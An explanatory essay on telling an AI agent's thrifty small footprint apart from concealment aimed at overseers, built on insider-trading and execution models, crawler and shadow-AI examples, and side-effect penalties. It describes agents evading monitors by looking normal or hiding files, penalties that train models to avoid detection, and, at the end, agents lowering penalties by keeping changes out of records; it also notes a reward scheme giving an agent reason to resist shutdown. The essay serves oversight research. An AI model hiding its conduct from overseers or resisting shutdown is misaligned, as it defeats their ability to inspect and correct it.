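# Telling an agent's small footprint from concealment

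## What a small footprint is and whom it hides from

Traders, web crawlers and AI agents can all do a lot of work while leaving little for others to notice. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop: the model picks an action, a tool such as a browser or command line carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. People who supervise agents, markets or computer networks regularly see slow, small or quiet activity and want to know the reason for it. An agent may be trying to save money, avoid burdening others, or avoid the people whose job is to check on it, and its activity can look the same in each case.

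A pension fund wants two million shares in a company and buys them a few hundred at a time, because one large visible order would drive the price up before the fund had finished. A director of the same company, who knows that a takeover bid is coming on Monday, also buys a few hundred at a time. The director is worried about the investigator who will look for unusual purchases after the announcement.

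A crawler, a program that downloads web pages automatically, fetches one page a minute from a small museum's website to avoid slowing the site for visitors. Another crawler does the same because its author has guessed that ten pages a minute would set off the museum's alarm.

A job runs overnight on a university's computing cluster at the lowest priority, taking only the processor time nobody else has claimed. Its owner may have permission and be in no hurry, or the job may be unapproved, and its low priority keeps it off the administrator's list of heavy users.

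An agent's *footprint* is the set of observable effects and traces it leaves: price moves, server load, computing time, files, log entries. For the pension fund, the expensive part is *price impact*, the change in price that a trader's own orders cause. A footprint can be small for any reason, whether or not the agent intended it. *Concealment* is conduct that an agent chooses because it keeps someone from learning what the agent did. That someone may be a *counterparty*, whom the agent deals with or affects but does not answer to, such as another trader or the owner of a website. It may also be an *overseer*, who has the right to inspect or correct the agent: its operator, its developer, an evaluator or a regulator. Concealment aimed at an overseer is *evasion of oversight*. The overseer's right can come from ownership, a contract or statute. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which *AI Agents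 Under EU Law* (2026) discusses, requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively.

A footprint can escape notice without being small in absolute terms. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), on finding runaway AI systems through publicly available information, argues that a capable agent only has to look normal. It can post at a human pace, use a real browser, and send its traffic through tools that administrators already use.

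### Hidden from whom

Most US stock exchanges offer concealment as a standard service. A trader can hide a whole order, or use an iceberg order to display only part of it. *Hide-and-Seek* (2022), a note from the exchange operator Cboe, says the reasons include affecting the market less and revealing less about the trader's position. The drawback is that displayed orders at the same price trade first. Even so, hidden orders made up about 9% of on-exchange volume in 2012 and more than 15% by September 2022. The US regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, treats the choice as routine, and its *Data Highlight 2013-02* (2013) simply measures how much trading results from it.

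The regulator can still see the order. SEC Rule 613 requires brokers and exchanges to report each order to a central record, the consolidated audit trail. They must report details including its "size (displayed and non-displayed)", mostly by 8 a.m. on the next trading day. An identifier links each order to any smaller orders it is split into. The exchanges and the staff who run the record must keep its contents confidential, so other traders do not see them.

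According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), regulators can use a code to follow one customer's trading across brokers and accounts, but since January 2026 the audit trail no longer has to hold customers' names. Investigators who want a name must ask the brokers for it. The SEC is now reviewing the whole system.

Other traders can't pick out the pension fund's slices from everybody else's orders, but the regulator can see from its records that they make up one purchase. Similarly, slicing may keep the purchases of the director who trades under his own name from being noticed that week, but it does little to hide them from an investigator who searches afterwards. A separate SEC rule requires anyone who trades two million shares, or $20 million worth, in a day to register as a large trader. The rule counts the day's total, so splitting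 it into smaller orders makes no difference.

AI agents have no such joint record, and different people see different parts of the footprint. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Owns This Agent?* that the affected website receives the agent's requests and the company hosting the language model sees the customer account behind it, but neither can link the two on its own. In one of their examples, a badly configured price-monitoring agent overwhelms another firm's service. The agent's footprint is enormous and the firm has every request in its logs, but it still cannot tell who deployed the agent.

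Visibility therefore always has an audience, and with two audiences there are four combinations.

| | Overseer can see it | Overseer cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| **Counterparty can see it** | A displayed order that the broker reports in full | An employee's unapproved AI agent that orders goods on a supplier's website: the supplier sees each order, the employer's IT department sees only an encrypted connection |
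| **Counterparty cannot see it** | A hidden order that the broker reports in full | Small purchases ahead of a takeover, through a relative's account that nobody connects with the director |

The employee's agent hides nothing from the supplier. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) studies agents like this one, which run on company laptops without approval. In network traffic, the IT department often sees only a connection to a content delivery service that unrelated websites also use, and cannot tell which program opened the connection.

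Real cases are more complicated than the table because an agent usually has several overseers with different records. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that each audience also needs different evidence. Developers need the full sequence of steps, auditors need the permissions and the version of the policy in force, and an outsider may need only the action that affected them, the name of the responsible organisation and a way to get the action corrected. If a log never reaches anyone with the power to act on it, the agent is about as well hidden as it would be without a log.

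### Allowed, hidden, and hidden on purpose

People who discuss quiet agents often confuse three questions: whether the conduct was allowed, whether it made the agent harder to see, and whether the agent chose it for that reason. For a hidden trading order, the answer to all three is yes. The order is legal concealment, but it doesn't evade oversight because the regulator has the details.

The typical employee in Canale and Soulis's account installs an AI agent to get more work done, without asking and often without knowing that a policy exists. The installation breaks the policy and is hard for the IT department to see, but the employee is not trying to hide it. Canale and Soulis also describe an evader, who breaks the same policy but tries to hide the agent by renaming its files or running it inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer within the real one.

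A different mistake in the company director's case is to treat proof that the trades were illegal as proof that the director split them up to hide them. The law forbids trading on inside knowledge, but anyone may buy in small lots. A director who never thought about investigators would still want a good price, which is a reason to split the trades. Similarly, a site's robots.txt file, where owners post their wishes for crawlers, is evidence of whether a visit was welcome, but not of why it was slow.

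Some terms include purpose in their definition. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers classify malware, uses "malware" only for code that someone deploys intending to compromise a system. The same code doing the same damage by accident does not count. The definition is reasonable, but nobody can apply it by inspecting the code.

Language models often write out *reasoning text* (also called chain of thought) while working out what to do, and this text is sometimes better evidence of their purpose than their conduct. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for spotting harmful steps in reasoning text, has one label for sentences about how to make something work and another for sentences about how to avoid getting caught. This distinction is usable when a sentence fits only one label. The pension fund's reasoning would fit both, because splitting its order into slices saves money partly by keeping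 other traders from seeing the order coming. Evading oversight is easier to distinguish from saving money, because hiding the order from a regulator doesn't get the fund a better price, provided the regulator wouldn't disclose it.

For software, "chosen because" means that the conduct depends on what an observer would learn from it. If the observer went away, or learned everything regardless, the conduct would change. This reading can be applied without settling whether a crawler wants anything.

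### What "indistinguishable" means

*Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) applies malware analysts' decades of experience with ambiguous traces to the evaluation of AI agents. In its examples, a program that creates a scheduled task may be malware ensuring it survives a restart, or it may be ordinary automation. Newly written files may belong to a ransom scheme or a cache, and an upload to a cloud folder may be theft or a backup. Defenders often compare what a program does in an analysis environment with what it does on a real machine, but the program may be evading them on the real machine too, only more subtly. The paper argues by analogy and reports no experiment, but its claim about traces hardly needs one, since one harmless program and one harmful program with the same trace are enough to show that the trace does not establish whether a program is harmful.

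Two explanations are *observationally equivalent*, or indistinguishable, when they predict the same data under the conditions that someone has observed. Write H₁ for thrift, H₂ for evasion, *c* for the conditions and *r* for what the observer records. Then H₁ and H₂ are indistinguishable over a set of conditions *C* when

P(*r* | H₁, *c*) = P(*r* | H₂, *c*) for every *c* in *C* and every possible record *r*.

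If both explanations make the data equally likely, more data of the same kind will not shift the odds between them. An investigator may still have reason to prefer one, perhaps because most slow crawlers turn out to be polite, but that reason comes from outside the data.

Two crawlers that behave alike may behave differently when conditions change. Suppose the polite crawler at the museum sets its pace by how quickly the server answers, and the evasive one by the rate its author thinks will trigger the alarm. On an ordinary day both fetch a page a minute. If the museum raises the alarm threshold to a hundred pages a minute and publishes the new figure, the polite crawler keeps its pace and the evasive one speeds up. If the server slows down instead, the polite crawler slows too and the evasive one carries on. A deliberate change of one condition, made to learn whether behaviour depends on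 it, is an *intervention*. An intervention can fail to reveal the difference if the evasive crawler's author misses the announcement or suspects a trap. In a language model the corresponding problem is *evaluation awareness*, the model's judgement, right or wrong, that it is being tested.

The other solution is to record more. Canale and Soulis call two programs behavioural twins when they differ only in identity, such as which remote service they connect to. Twins match in everything a behaviour-only detector measures, such as which processes start which and how many connections they open and when, so a detector that ignores identity has to classify them the same way. Canale and Soulis tested this on one Windows workstation with 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 harmless workloads, each run five times. Two simple behavioural rules flagged every harmless twin as an agent. A detector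 that also checked the remote service flagged none of the harmless twins and caught every agent in most runs.

They call their own bench too small to rank detectors, which seems right. The extra record also shows only whether a program that runs commands is talking to an AI model. It doesn't show why the program runs quietly, and they treat whether anyone authorised it as a matter of identity and policy. An agent that worked only intermittently turned up in about one scan in three. Such a scan would miss it just as often whether its owner had spaced out the work to save money or to avoid the scan.

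Not every additional record helps. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, represents an observer by the cases it cannot tell apart, and proves that an added monitor sharpens an evaluation only if it distinguishes two cases that no existing monitor does. A second copy of the museum's request log would therefore add nothing. The crawler's settings file might help a lot, although formal results show limits on how much any record of behaviour alone can reveal about a motive.

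### How training can produce either kind of quiet

Many of an AI agent's habits come from training. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score, called the *reward*, is a number based on whatever the scorer could measure, and it does not include the reasons for the score. A *training pressure* is any feature of training that makes a behaviour more likely by rewarding it or penalising its alternatives, whether or not the developer intended that behaviour.

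A small calculation shows how two quite different pressures can reward the same conduct. Suppose a model earns G(*f*) for what it gets done with a footprint of size *f*. One developer charges *c* points per unit of footprint, because computing time costs money, and the model does best by maximising

G(*f*) − *c f*.

Another developer charges nothing for computing time but imposes a *detection penalty*, a cost that falls on the agent only if an overseer notices the conduct. Say the penalty is *D* points and the chance of notice is *k f*, growing in step with the footprint. On average the model now does best by maximising

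G(*f*) − *k D f*.

The two formulas are the same whenever *c* equals *kD*. For example, if each processor-hour carries a 1% chance of notice and the penalty is 200 points, the second model learns to behave exactly like a model that loses two points for every processor-hour it uses.

If the second developer switches off the monitoring and continues training, the model trained with a fee stays frugal, while the model trained with a penalty for getting noticed expands. Switching off the monitoring after training has ended may change nothing. A model that never had any sign of whether an overseer was watching could not learn to vary its conduct with the overseer's presence, so it learned to be quiet all the time and stays quiet when nobody is watching. By the plain reading of "because", this model is not concealing anything now, even though a penalty for getting noticed made it quiet. Removing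 the observer will no longer reveal that origin, so an overseer who wants to know it has to examine the training.

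## Trading models: hiding from the market and hiding from the regulator

Large orders can cost a trader money by moving the price unfavorably and, if the trading is illegal, by raising the chance of prosecution. These costs correspond to the fee and the detection penalty that a developer might use in training. Economists have studied them for about forty years. Their early models include only the price cost. Recent ones add a regulator, and under some conditions they separate the two reasons for keeping orders small.

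### Slicing to save money

In *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, Almgren and Chriss (1999) studied a trader who must sell a block of shares by a deadline and has no inside knowledge of where the price will go.

Selling lowers the price in two ways. A large order uses up the buyers who were willing to pay the most, and the rest goes to buyers who offer less. This temporary impact fades as new buyers arrive. Other traders also notice the selling and permanently lower their offers, which is called permanent impact. In the simplest version of the model, permanent impact depends only on how many shares the trader sells in total, so slicing does almost nothing to reduce it. Slicing does reduce the temporary impact, and to that extent the pension fund would gain from slicing its order even if everyone knew its plan.

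Leaving out fees, the temporary cost of an order for *x* shares is η*x*², where η measures how sensitive the price is. The cost grows with the square because a larger order gets a worse price and gets it on more shares. If the trader splits a total of *X* shares into *n* equal orders, far enough apart for the market to recover, the cost is

*n* × η(*X*/*n*)² = η*X*²/*n*.

With *X* = 100,000 shares and η = 0.000001 dollars, a single order costs $10,000, ten equal orders cost $1,000 in total, and a hundred cost $100. For a given number of orders, equal sizes cost the least, because moving a share from a larger order to a smaller one saves more on the larger order than it adds to the smaller.

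The drawback is that the price may fall while the trader waits. Suppose the share typically moves 50 cents a day and the trader sells one slice a day for ten days. Slicing saves $9,000 on average, but by Almgren and Chriss's formula the proceeds now have a standard deviation of about $84,000. A trader who dislikes that uncertainty minimises

expected cost + *a* × variance of cost,

where *a* is the strength of the dislike. At *a* = 0 the best plan is equal slices right up to the deadline. At higher values the trader sells quickly at first and tapers off, and the pace rises with the share's volatility and falls with its price impact. A small step away from equal slices removes a lot of risk for very little extra cost, so almost any trader who dislikes risk should take it.

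The model doesn't include a regulator, so the best schedule would stay the same if one began inspecting every order. An investigator who sees only the schedule learns little, because nobody can observe *a* directly and some value of it will fit either an even pace or an early rush. A seller who leaves most of the block until the end is harder to explain, because that plan costs more and carries more risk. In this model, only someone who enjoys risk would choose it.

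### Hiding information from the market

Unlike the pension fund, the director has private information about the company's prospects. Most later work on such traders builds on the model in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985). Its "insider" is anyone with private information, whether or not trading on it is legal.

In the one-period version, the insider knows a share's eventual value, *v*. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to that value, such as needing cash. A market maker, a dealer who takes the other side of every order, sees only the total of the insider's order *x* and the noise traders' order *u*. The market maker estimates *v* from that total and sets the price equal to the estimate. Before trading, everyone but the insider believes *v* is normally distributed with mean *p*₀ and variance Σ₀. The noise traders' order is also normally distributed, with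 mean zero and variance σ².

Suppose the market maker raises the price by λ dollars for every share in the total order. The insider then expects to earn (*v* − *p*₀ − λ*x*)*x*, which is largest at *x* = (*v* − *p*₀)/2λ. The market maker can work this out too, and chooses λ accordingly. In the resulting equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its rule:

*x* = β(*v* − *p*₀) and *p* = *p*₀ + λ(*x* + *u*),

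with β = σ/√Σ₀ and λ = √Σ₀/(2σ).

If a share is priced at $50, with √Σ₀ = $2 and σ = 10,000 shares, then λ is $0.0001 per share and β is 5,000 shares per dollar. An insider who knows that the share is worth $53 does best by buying 15,000 shares, at an average price of $51.50, for an expected profit of $22,500. Buying twice as many would push the average price to $53, which would reveal all of the insider's information and leave no profit.

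Kyle describes the noise traders as "camouflage which conceals his trading from market makers". The insider places no value on secrecy itself, but chooses the size of the order based on what the market maker can infer from it. If the market maker ignored the orders and kept the price at $50, the insider would buy as many shares as possible. Limiting the order is concealment from a counterparty by the definition used here, and the insider does it to maximise profit.

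When Kyle allows many rounds of trading, the insider spreads the purchases out, and the price gradually comes to reflect the whole secret by the close. So an insider who seeks only profit will also make many small purchases, as the director does. Such an insider also has reason to prefer busy markets, because twice as much noise trading lets the insider trade twice as much at the same prices and earn twice the profit.

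### Adding noise when others will read the record

Officers and directors of US companies must report trades in their company's shares to the SEC after making them, and the reports are public. Huddart, Hughes and Levine (2001), in *Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades*, added such a rule to Kyle's model. Under the rule, prices reflect the insider's private information sooner and the insider earns less. The insider also trades partly at random, which Huddart and colleagues call dissimulation.

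In a market with two rounds of trading, if the insider's first order were always 5,000 shares for each dollar of mispricing, anyone could divide the published order by 5,000 and learn the mispricing before the second round. The insider therefore adds a random number of shares to the first order. *Inside Trading, Public Disclosure and Imperfect Competition* (Gong and Liu, 2011) gives the equations for any number of insiders. With one insider, the first order has the same variance as the noise traders' order, with half coming from the mispricing and half from the random shares.

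With the numbers above, an insider who knows the share is worth $53 buys about 10,600 shares on average in the first round, but the random part of the order has a standard deviation of about 7,100. About one time in fifteen, the insider sells instead. Averaged over all the share values the insider might know, the first order is in the wrong direction a quarter of the time. A wrong-way sale loses money, but the price falls once the sale is reported, and the insider can then buy more cheaply in the second round. In equilibrium the loss and the gain balance exactly, so randomizing the first order doesn't lower the insider's expected profit. The final order contains no noise because there is no later profit to protect.

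Such noise is better evidence of motive than slicing is. Almgren and Chriss's seller has no reason to add it, and neither does Kyle's insider, who has a single best order size and would do worse on average by changing it at random. A trader who randomises before each publication and stops doing so when no further trading remains evidently cares what readers of the report will learn.

The insider in this model adds noise to hide information from other traders. The insider reports every trade accurately and faces no penalty, so the noise is not evasion of oversight, even though the reports go to a regulator. If the SEC kept the reports confidential, as it must with its audit trail, the market maker would be back in the position it has in Kyle's model, and the insider would have no reason to add noise. An insider who feared the SEC might well keep placing some wrong-way trades to make the record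 look innocent. That last step goes beyond Huddart and colleagues' model, which has no prosecutor, but the comparison suggests that changing who reads a record could reveal more than rereading it.

### Adding a regulator who can punish

*Wealth or Stealth?* (Ma, Xia and Zhang, 2025) combines price impact and prosecution in one model. The share is worth either 1 or 0, and the insider knows which. Each of *N* ordinary traders places an independent order with a typical size of one unit. Their purchases and sales mostly cancel, so their net order is typically about √*N* units. The market maker sees only the total order, as in Kyle's model.

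After the trade, the regulator may prosecute. For an order of size *z* the chance of a successful prosecution is

1 − exp(−*h*(*z*/*N*ᵇ)),

where *h* is zero if the insider doesn't trade and rises with the size of the order. The exponent *b* measures how much cover the crowd gives. At *b* = 0 the regulator finds the insider just as easily in a large crowd as in a small one, and at higher values a larger crowd hides a larger order. A convicted insider forfeits the profit and may pay more on top. US civil penalties can reach three times the profit, and criminal penalties, which in the model grow with the size of the order, can come in addition.

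Ma and colleagues find that the insider's best order grows as *N*, the number of ordinary traders, to the power γ. They call γ the stealth index, although a lower value means more stealth. With 10,000 ordinary traders, and ignoring a constant factor, the order is 100 units at γ = 1/2, the same scale as the ordinary traders' net order. It is 10 units at γ = 1/4 and one unit at γ = 0, the same as any ordinary trader's. When the only penalties are civil, γ equals the smaller of *b* and 1/2.

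The price depends heavily on the size of the insider's order. Suppose the two values are equally likely, so the price starts at 0.50, and the crowd's orders happen to cancel. If the market maker expects an insider to order 100 units, a total of 100 is strong evidence of good news and the price jumps to 0.88. If the market maker expects an order of 10 units, a total of 10 could easily have come from the crowd, and the price rises only to 0.505.

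The insider's order is *N*^γ and the crowd's is *N*^½, so their ratio is *N*^(γ−½). For γ = 1/4, that ratio is a tenth with 10,000 ordinary traders and a hundredth with 100 million. For any γ below 1/2, the ratio and the price impact both shrink towards zero as the crowd grows. Price impact therefore doesn't explain why the insider stops at 10 units when there are 10,000 traders, since doubling the order would nearly double the profit. In the model, only fear of prosecution can explain the restraint.

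In the limit the calculation is short. Let *y* be the order divided by *N*^γ, let the chance of escaping prosecution be exp(−*y*²), and let a convicted insider forfeit the profit and pay twice as much again. For each unit of profit per share, the insider then expects

*y* × [exp(−*y*²) − 2(1 − exp(−*y*²))],

which is largest at *y* ≈ 0.35, where the chance of prosecution is just under 12%. If a convicted insider only had to give the profit back, the best *y* would be about 0.71 and the insider would accept a 39% chance of prosecution. The value of the secret has dropped out of the problem. It multiplies the gains and the penalties alike, so the insider buys the same amount on a small tip as on a large one, whereas Kyle's insider buys in proportion to the tip. This contrast would be useful to an investigator, but it depends on penalties that are proportional to profit. Once Ma and colleagues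 add criminal penalties based on the order itself, the value of the secret matters again.

Severe criminal penalties also lower γ itself. If *b* = 0.3 and both the criminal penalty and *h* grow with the square of the order, γ falls from 0.3 to 0.2. With 10,000 ordinary traders, this reduces the order from about 16 units to about 6.

Without severe criminal penalties, the price impact vanishes only if *b* is below 1/2. In one of the detection schemes that Ma and colleagues describe, the regulator opens an investigation when the market's total order is abnormally lopsided. Because the regulator and the market maker see the same total, the crowd hides the insider equally well from both, and *b* is exactly 1/2. An insider who faces only civil penalties then trades on Kyle's scale. Price impact and legal risk both discourage a larger order, and we can no longer tell which of them matters from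 how orders grow with the crowd. Under civil penalties, we can distinguish the two motives only if the regulator can detect the insider among the crowd better than the market maker can, for instance by examining individual accounts. Under severe criminal penalties, we can distinguish them even without that advantage, because the penalties rise faster than the profit as the order grows. If *b* is 1/2 and both the criminal penalty and *h* again grow with the square of the order, γ is 1/3, and the price impact still vanishes as the crowd grows.

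### What the prosecuted cases add

Ma and colleagues fitted the model to two sets of SEC cases, the first with 320 defendants from 1980 to 1989 and the second with 530 cases from 1995 to 2018. They tried penalties of one, two and three times the profit.

| | 1980–1989 | 1995–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Insider's volume, in shares | 9,819 (average) | 4,900 (median) |
| Insider's share of total volume (median) | 11.3% | 2.6% |
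| Estimated number of ordinary traders (lower bound) | 46,000–62,000 | 109,000 |
| Estimated γ | 0.21–0.30 | 0.14–0.20 |

Every estimate of γ is below 1/2. With a penalty of twice the profit, the 1980s figures imply that an insider's order is about 17 times an ordinary trader's and a thirteenth of the crowd's net order. Ma and colleagues take the lower values in the second period as a sign that insiders became more careful, probably because enforcement became stricter.

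The estimates are weaker evidence of fear than they look. The SEC's files contain only insiders whom it caught. The fitting formulas allow for that, but Ma and colleagues fit a version in which every insider trades the same amount, so the correction has no effect. They also couldn't estimate the size of the crowd and the size of an ordinary order separately, and assumed a typical order of 1,000 shares. With 100 shares instead, the same equations move one of the 1980s estimates from 0.27 to about 0.34, which is still below 1/2, but the exact figure depends a good deal on the assumption. The comparison between periods uses an average for one and a median for the other. A few very large trades raise an average much more than a median, so some of the apparent increase in caution may come from this mismatch.

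A more basic problem is that the model assumes the insider has unlimited money. The 1980s defendants traded about $300,000 a day on average, which may have been all that some of them could raise. A trader who runs out of cash also places orders far smaller than the crowd's, and in the fit this would look like stealth. Because γ is a rate of growth, it would help to know whether, and how fast, insiders' orders grow with the crowd across many shares. Ma and colleagues instead infer γ from the typical order size in each period.

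With treble penalties, the model implies an 11.6% chance of prosecution, reasonably close to the 15% detection rate that another study estimated for 1996 to 2016. But the 11.6% follows from the assumed penalty and the assumed form of *h*, and doesn't depend on γ or the size of the crowd. If the insider only has to give the profit back, the implied chance rises to 39%. The match therefore supports the assumed penalties more than the estimates of stealth. Studies that follow informed traders directly can better test the motive.

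### When the danger of prosecution is about to end

The insider in Ma and colleagues' model trades once. In Qiao and Xia (2026), *Insider and stealth trading with dynamic legal risk*, trading and surveillance both run continuously until the company announces its news. The regulator can catch the insider at any moment, and is more likely to when the insider is trading fast. Prosecution ends the trading, makes the secret public and takes away the profit. Any criminal penalty depends on the whole record of trades. The crowd is again so large that the insider's orders don't move the price.

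The best schedule depends on how detection and punishment work. If the chance of detection rises in proportion to the trading rate and criminal penalties rise more than proportionally, the insider starts slowly and speeds up, because the regulator has less and less time to act. The rate grows without limit as the announcement approaches, although the total amount traded stays finite. If the penalty grows with the square of the trading rate and accumulates evenly over time, the rate doubles whenever the remaining time falls to an eighth of what it was.

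In another case, detection is much more sensitive to large trades than to small ones, so speeding up at the end is too dangerous and the insider trades at a constant rate throughout. If there are no criminal penalties and detection is proportional to the trading rate, only the total matters, so the insider does equally well buying everything early, everything late or a little each day.

A seller who is indifferent to risk in Almgren and Chriss's model also trades at a constant rate, so an even schedule fits both a cost-conscious fund and an insider avoiding the regulator. Trading faster as an announcement approaches is odd for a fund that dislikes risk. It suggests that the trader has private information, but not that the trader fears prosecution. Qiao and Xia point out that insiders also trade more intensely near the announcement in earlier versions of Kyle's model, which have no regulator.

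Qiao and Xia also argue that higher penalties can't make up for weaker scrutiny. In their formula for the constant-rate case, higher penalties still deter, but much less when the insider has a safe way to trade. When the chance of detection grows with the square of the trading rate and the criminal penalty accumulates evenly, doubling the penalty cuts the insider's trading by about 21%. When the chance of detection grows with the twelfth power, so that the regulator hardly notices small trades, doubling the penalty cuts it by only about 5%. The comparison is imperfect because, in the constant-rate case, the penalty also falls more heavily on the busiest trading as detection of small trades gets worse.

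### Changing the scrutiny and holding the price cost fixed

All of these traders keep their orders small, but they would react differently to a change in one condition.

| Trader | If orders stopped moving the price | If the regulator stopped looking |
|---|---|---|
| Seller with no secret (Almgren and Chriss) | Sells everything at once, to avoid price risk | No change |
| Insider (Kyle) | Trades as much as possible | No change |
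| Insider whose trades become public (Huddart and colleagues) | Trades as much as possible, with no added noise | No change while publication continues |
| Insider in a large crowd who risks prosecution (Ma and colleagues, with γ below 1/2) | Almost no change | Trades on the scale of Kyle's insider |

The right-hand column is the most useful one for detecting evasion of oversight. If a trader's orders grow when scrutiny falls, while the price impact of a given order size stays the same, then trying to reduce price impact can't explain the change. This wouldn't show that the trading was illegal, since a lawful trader may also place smaller orders to avoid the paperwork that comes with large ones.

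Holding the price cost fixed is difficult because it often changes together with the regulatory risk. On a busy day, the crowd hides an order from both the market maker and the regulator. If the crowd grows from 10,000 to a million ordinary traders, an order at γ = 1/2 grows from 100 units to 1,000 and an order at γ = 1/4 grows from 10 to about 32. Both traders place larger orders on busy days, so a suspect's larger order is little evidence of motive. A publicised crackdown also changes both the cost and the risk. Market makers who expect fewer insiders will move the price less for each order, which makes large orders cheaper just as they become riskier. A better comparison would use a change that only the regulator's targets notice, such as a new rule that lets investigators see through a type of account that market makers never could.

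The prediction also assumes that the trader knows the chance of detection at every order size and the penalty that would follow, and picks the best order exactly. Real insiders may misjudge both, and a change in scrutiny that they never hear about will not affect them. The models include only one company's stock, so the insider can't switch to options or to a competitor's stock when surveillance tightens. They also include only one insider. Gong and Liu find that when two or more insiders share a secret and can trade very often, each rushes to trade before the others and the secret is out almost at once. Insiders who fear the regulator may therefore still trade conspicuously if they have rivals. Finally, the regulator in the models follows a fixed rule, whereas a real one who had read Ma and colleagues' paper might start looking for medium-sized orders.

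None of these papers is about AI agents, so applying their results to one is an inference. The closest counterpart to an insider with γ below 1/2 would be an agent that keeps its footprint small where a larger one would cost its operator almost nothing, for example by running a job at low priority on an idle cluster. Its overseer could reduce the monitoring, keep the cost of computing the same and see whether the job expands. If it did, thrift would be a poor explanation for the small footprint. If it didn't, the overseer would have learned less than a regulator would from the same result with one of these traders, because the traders recalculate their best order whenever conditions change, whereas an AI agent may just be keeping a habit from training.

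## Penalties on side effects and the motives that behaviour leaves open

An AI agent can also pick up quiet habits from a penalty that its developer added for safety. A reward for carrying a box across a room doesn't mention the vase in the way, and nobody can list everything else that the agent should leave alone. Some researchers have therefore tried deducting points for changing the world at all. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the general form of this method, *impact regularisation*:

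reward = task reward − λ × *d*(current state, baseline state).

The baseline is the state the world would otherwise be in, *d* measures how far the actual state departs from it, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is meant to produce an agent with a small footprint and nothing to hide. Whether it does depends on the baseline and on how the designer defines *d*.

### Measuring a change

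Every action has some small physical effect on everything else, so a measure of impact has to pick out the changes that matter. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) compare the world with the AI switched on to one where it never was. They suggest describing both worlds by millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI could then hardly have a large effect without changing some of these facts.

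Later measures are based on what the agent could still do. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) introduced *relative reachability*, which compares how easily the agent could reach each possible state of the world from the current state and from the baseline, ignores any improvements, and averages the losses. An agent that breaks a vase can no longer reach any state in which that vase is whole, and breaking a hundred vases puts many more states out of reach. A cruder measure, based only on how hard it would be to get back to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty in both cases, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the other ninety-nine.

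*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, looks at goals instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a list of extra reward functions, which serve only to measure its abilities. Write *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) for the most that the agent could go on to collect under the *i*th of these after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ for doing nothing. Then

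PENALTY(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|,

and the agent maximises

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × PENALTY(*s*, *a*) / SCALE(*s*),

where *R* is the task reward. SCALE(*s*) is usually the sum of the *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅), and dividing by it stops the choice of units from affecting the penalty.

Suppose an agent has two extra goals, one that needs a vase and is worth 8 if the agent does nothing, and one that needs a door and is worth 12. Breaking the vase on the way to the door changes these values to 0 and 13. The changes add up to 8 + 1 = 9, which is divided by a scale of 20 and multiplied by λ. At λ = 0.67, the usual setting in the paper, the agent loses about 0.3 points. In small grid worlds, agents avoided side effects even when the extra goals were randomly generated, and as few as five goals were enough.

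### The baseline, and putting things back

The obvious baseline for a side-effect penalty is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues test it in a conveyor-belt restaurant where a customer is about to eat a dish of sushi. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent penalized for every irreversible departure from the starting state takes the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it.

Comparing with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing all along removes this problem, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it can lead the agent to undo its earlier effects to get back to the baseline, which is called *offsetting*. Suppose a vase is moving towards the end of the belt, where it will fall and break, and the agent earns one point for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalised for keeping it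 intact. If the penalty is 0.1 points for each step the vase spends off the belt, and 20 steps remain, rescuing the vase and keeping it safe earns 1 − 2 = −1. Putting it back after one step earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, but the vase then breaks, so here offsetting undoes the benefit of the task.

An offsetting agent isn't concealing anything by the definition used here, although Lindner and colleagues describe it as one that "covers up its tracks". It doesn't consider what anyone knows, so it would put the vase back even with its overseer watching. An observer who arrived late might well conclude that no agent had been there.

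Offsetting can also be what the owner wants. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. The wind will knock over a vase indoors unless the agent shuts the door behind it.

AUP uses a *stepwise* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, after everything the agent has already done. The agent is penalised once for rescuing the vase on the belt, and putting it back does not cancel the penalty. Unfortunately, shutting the front door does not cancel the penalty for opening it either. The agent is penalised for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, and from then on inaction would result in a broken vase. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues recommend returning to a baseline of inaction from the start for this reason. Their remedy for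 bad offsetting is to keep rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that this continuing reward gives the agent a new reason to prevent its own shutdown. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) suggest a compromise in which the agent undoes recent effects but leaves old ones alone, since people may have made plans around them.

An investigator who finds that an agent restored every file and closed every door can't conclude much about why it did so. The agent may have been hiding something, but an agent that was only trying to limit its side effects would leave the same evidence, and so would one whose side-effect penalty used a badly chosen baseline.

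### When the penalty rewards hiding

So far *d* has compared actual states of the world. In practice someone usually has to compute it from sensors, logs or people's reports, and the formula becomes

reward = task reward − λ × *d*(record of current state, record of baseline state).

An agent can lower its penalty either by changing the world less or by keeping the change out of the record. Both count the same under the formula, so the agent does best with whichever is easier.

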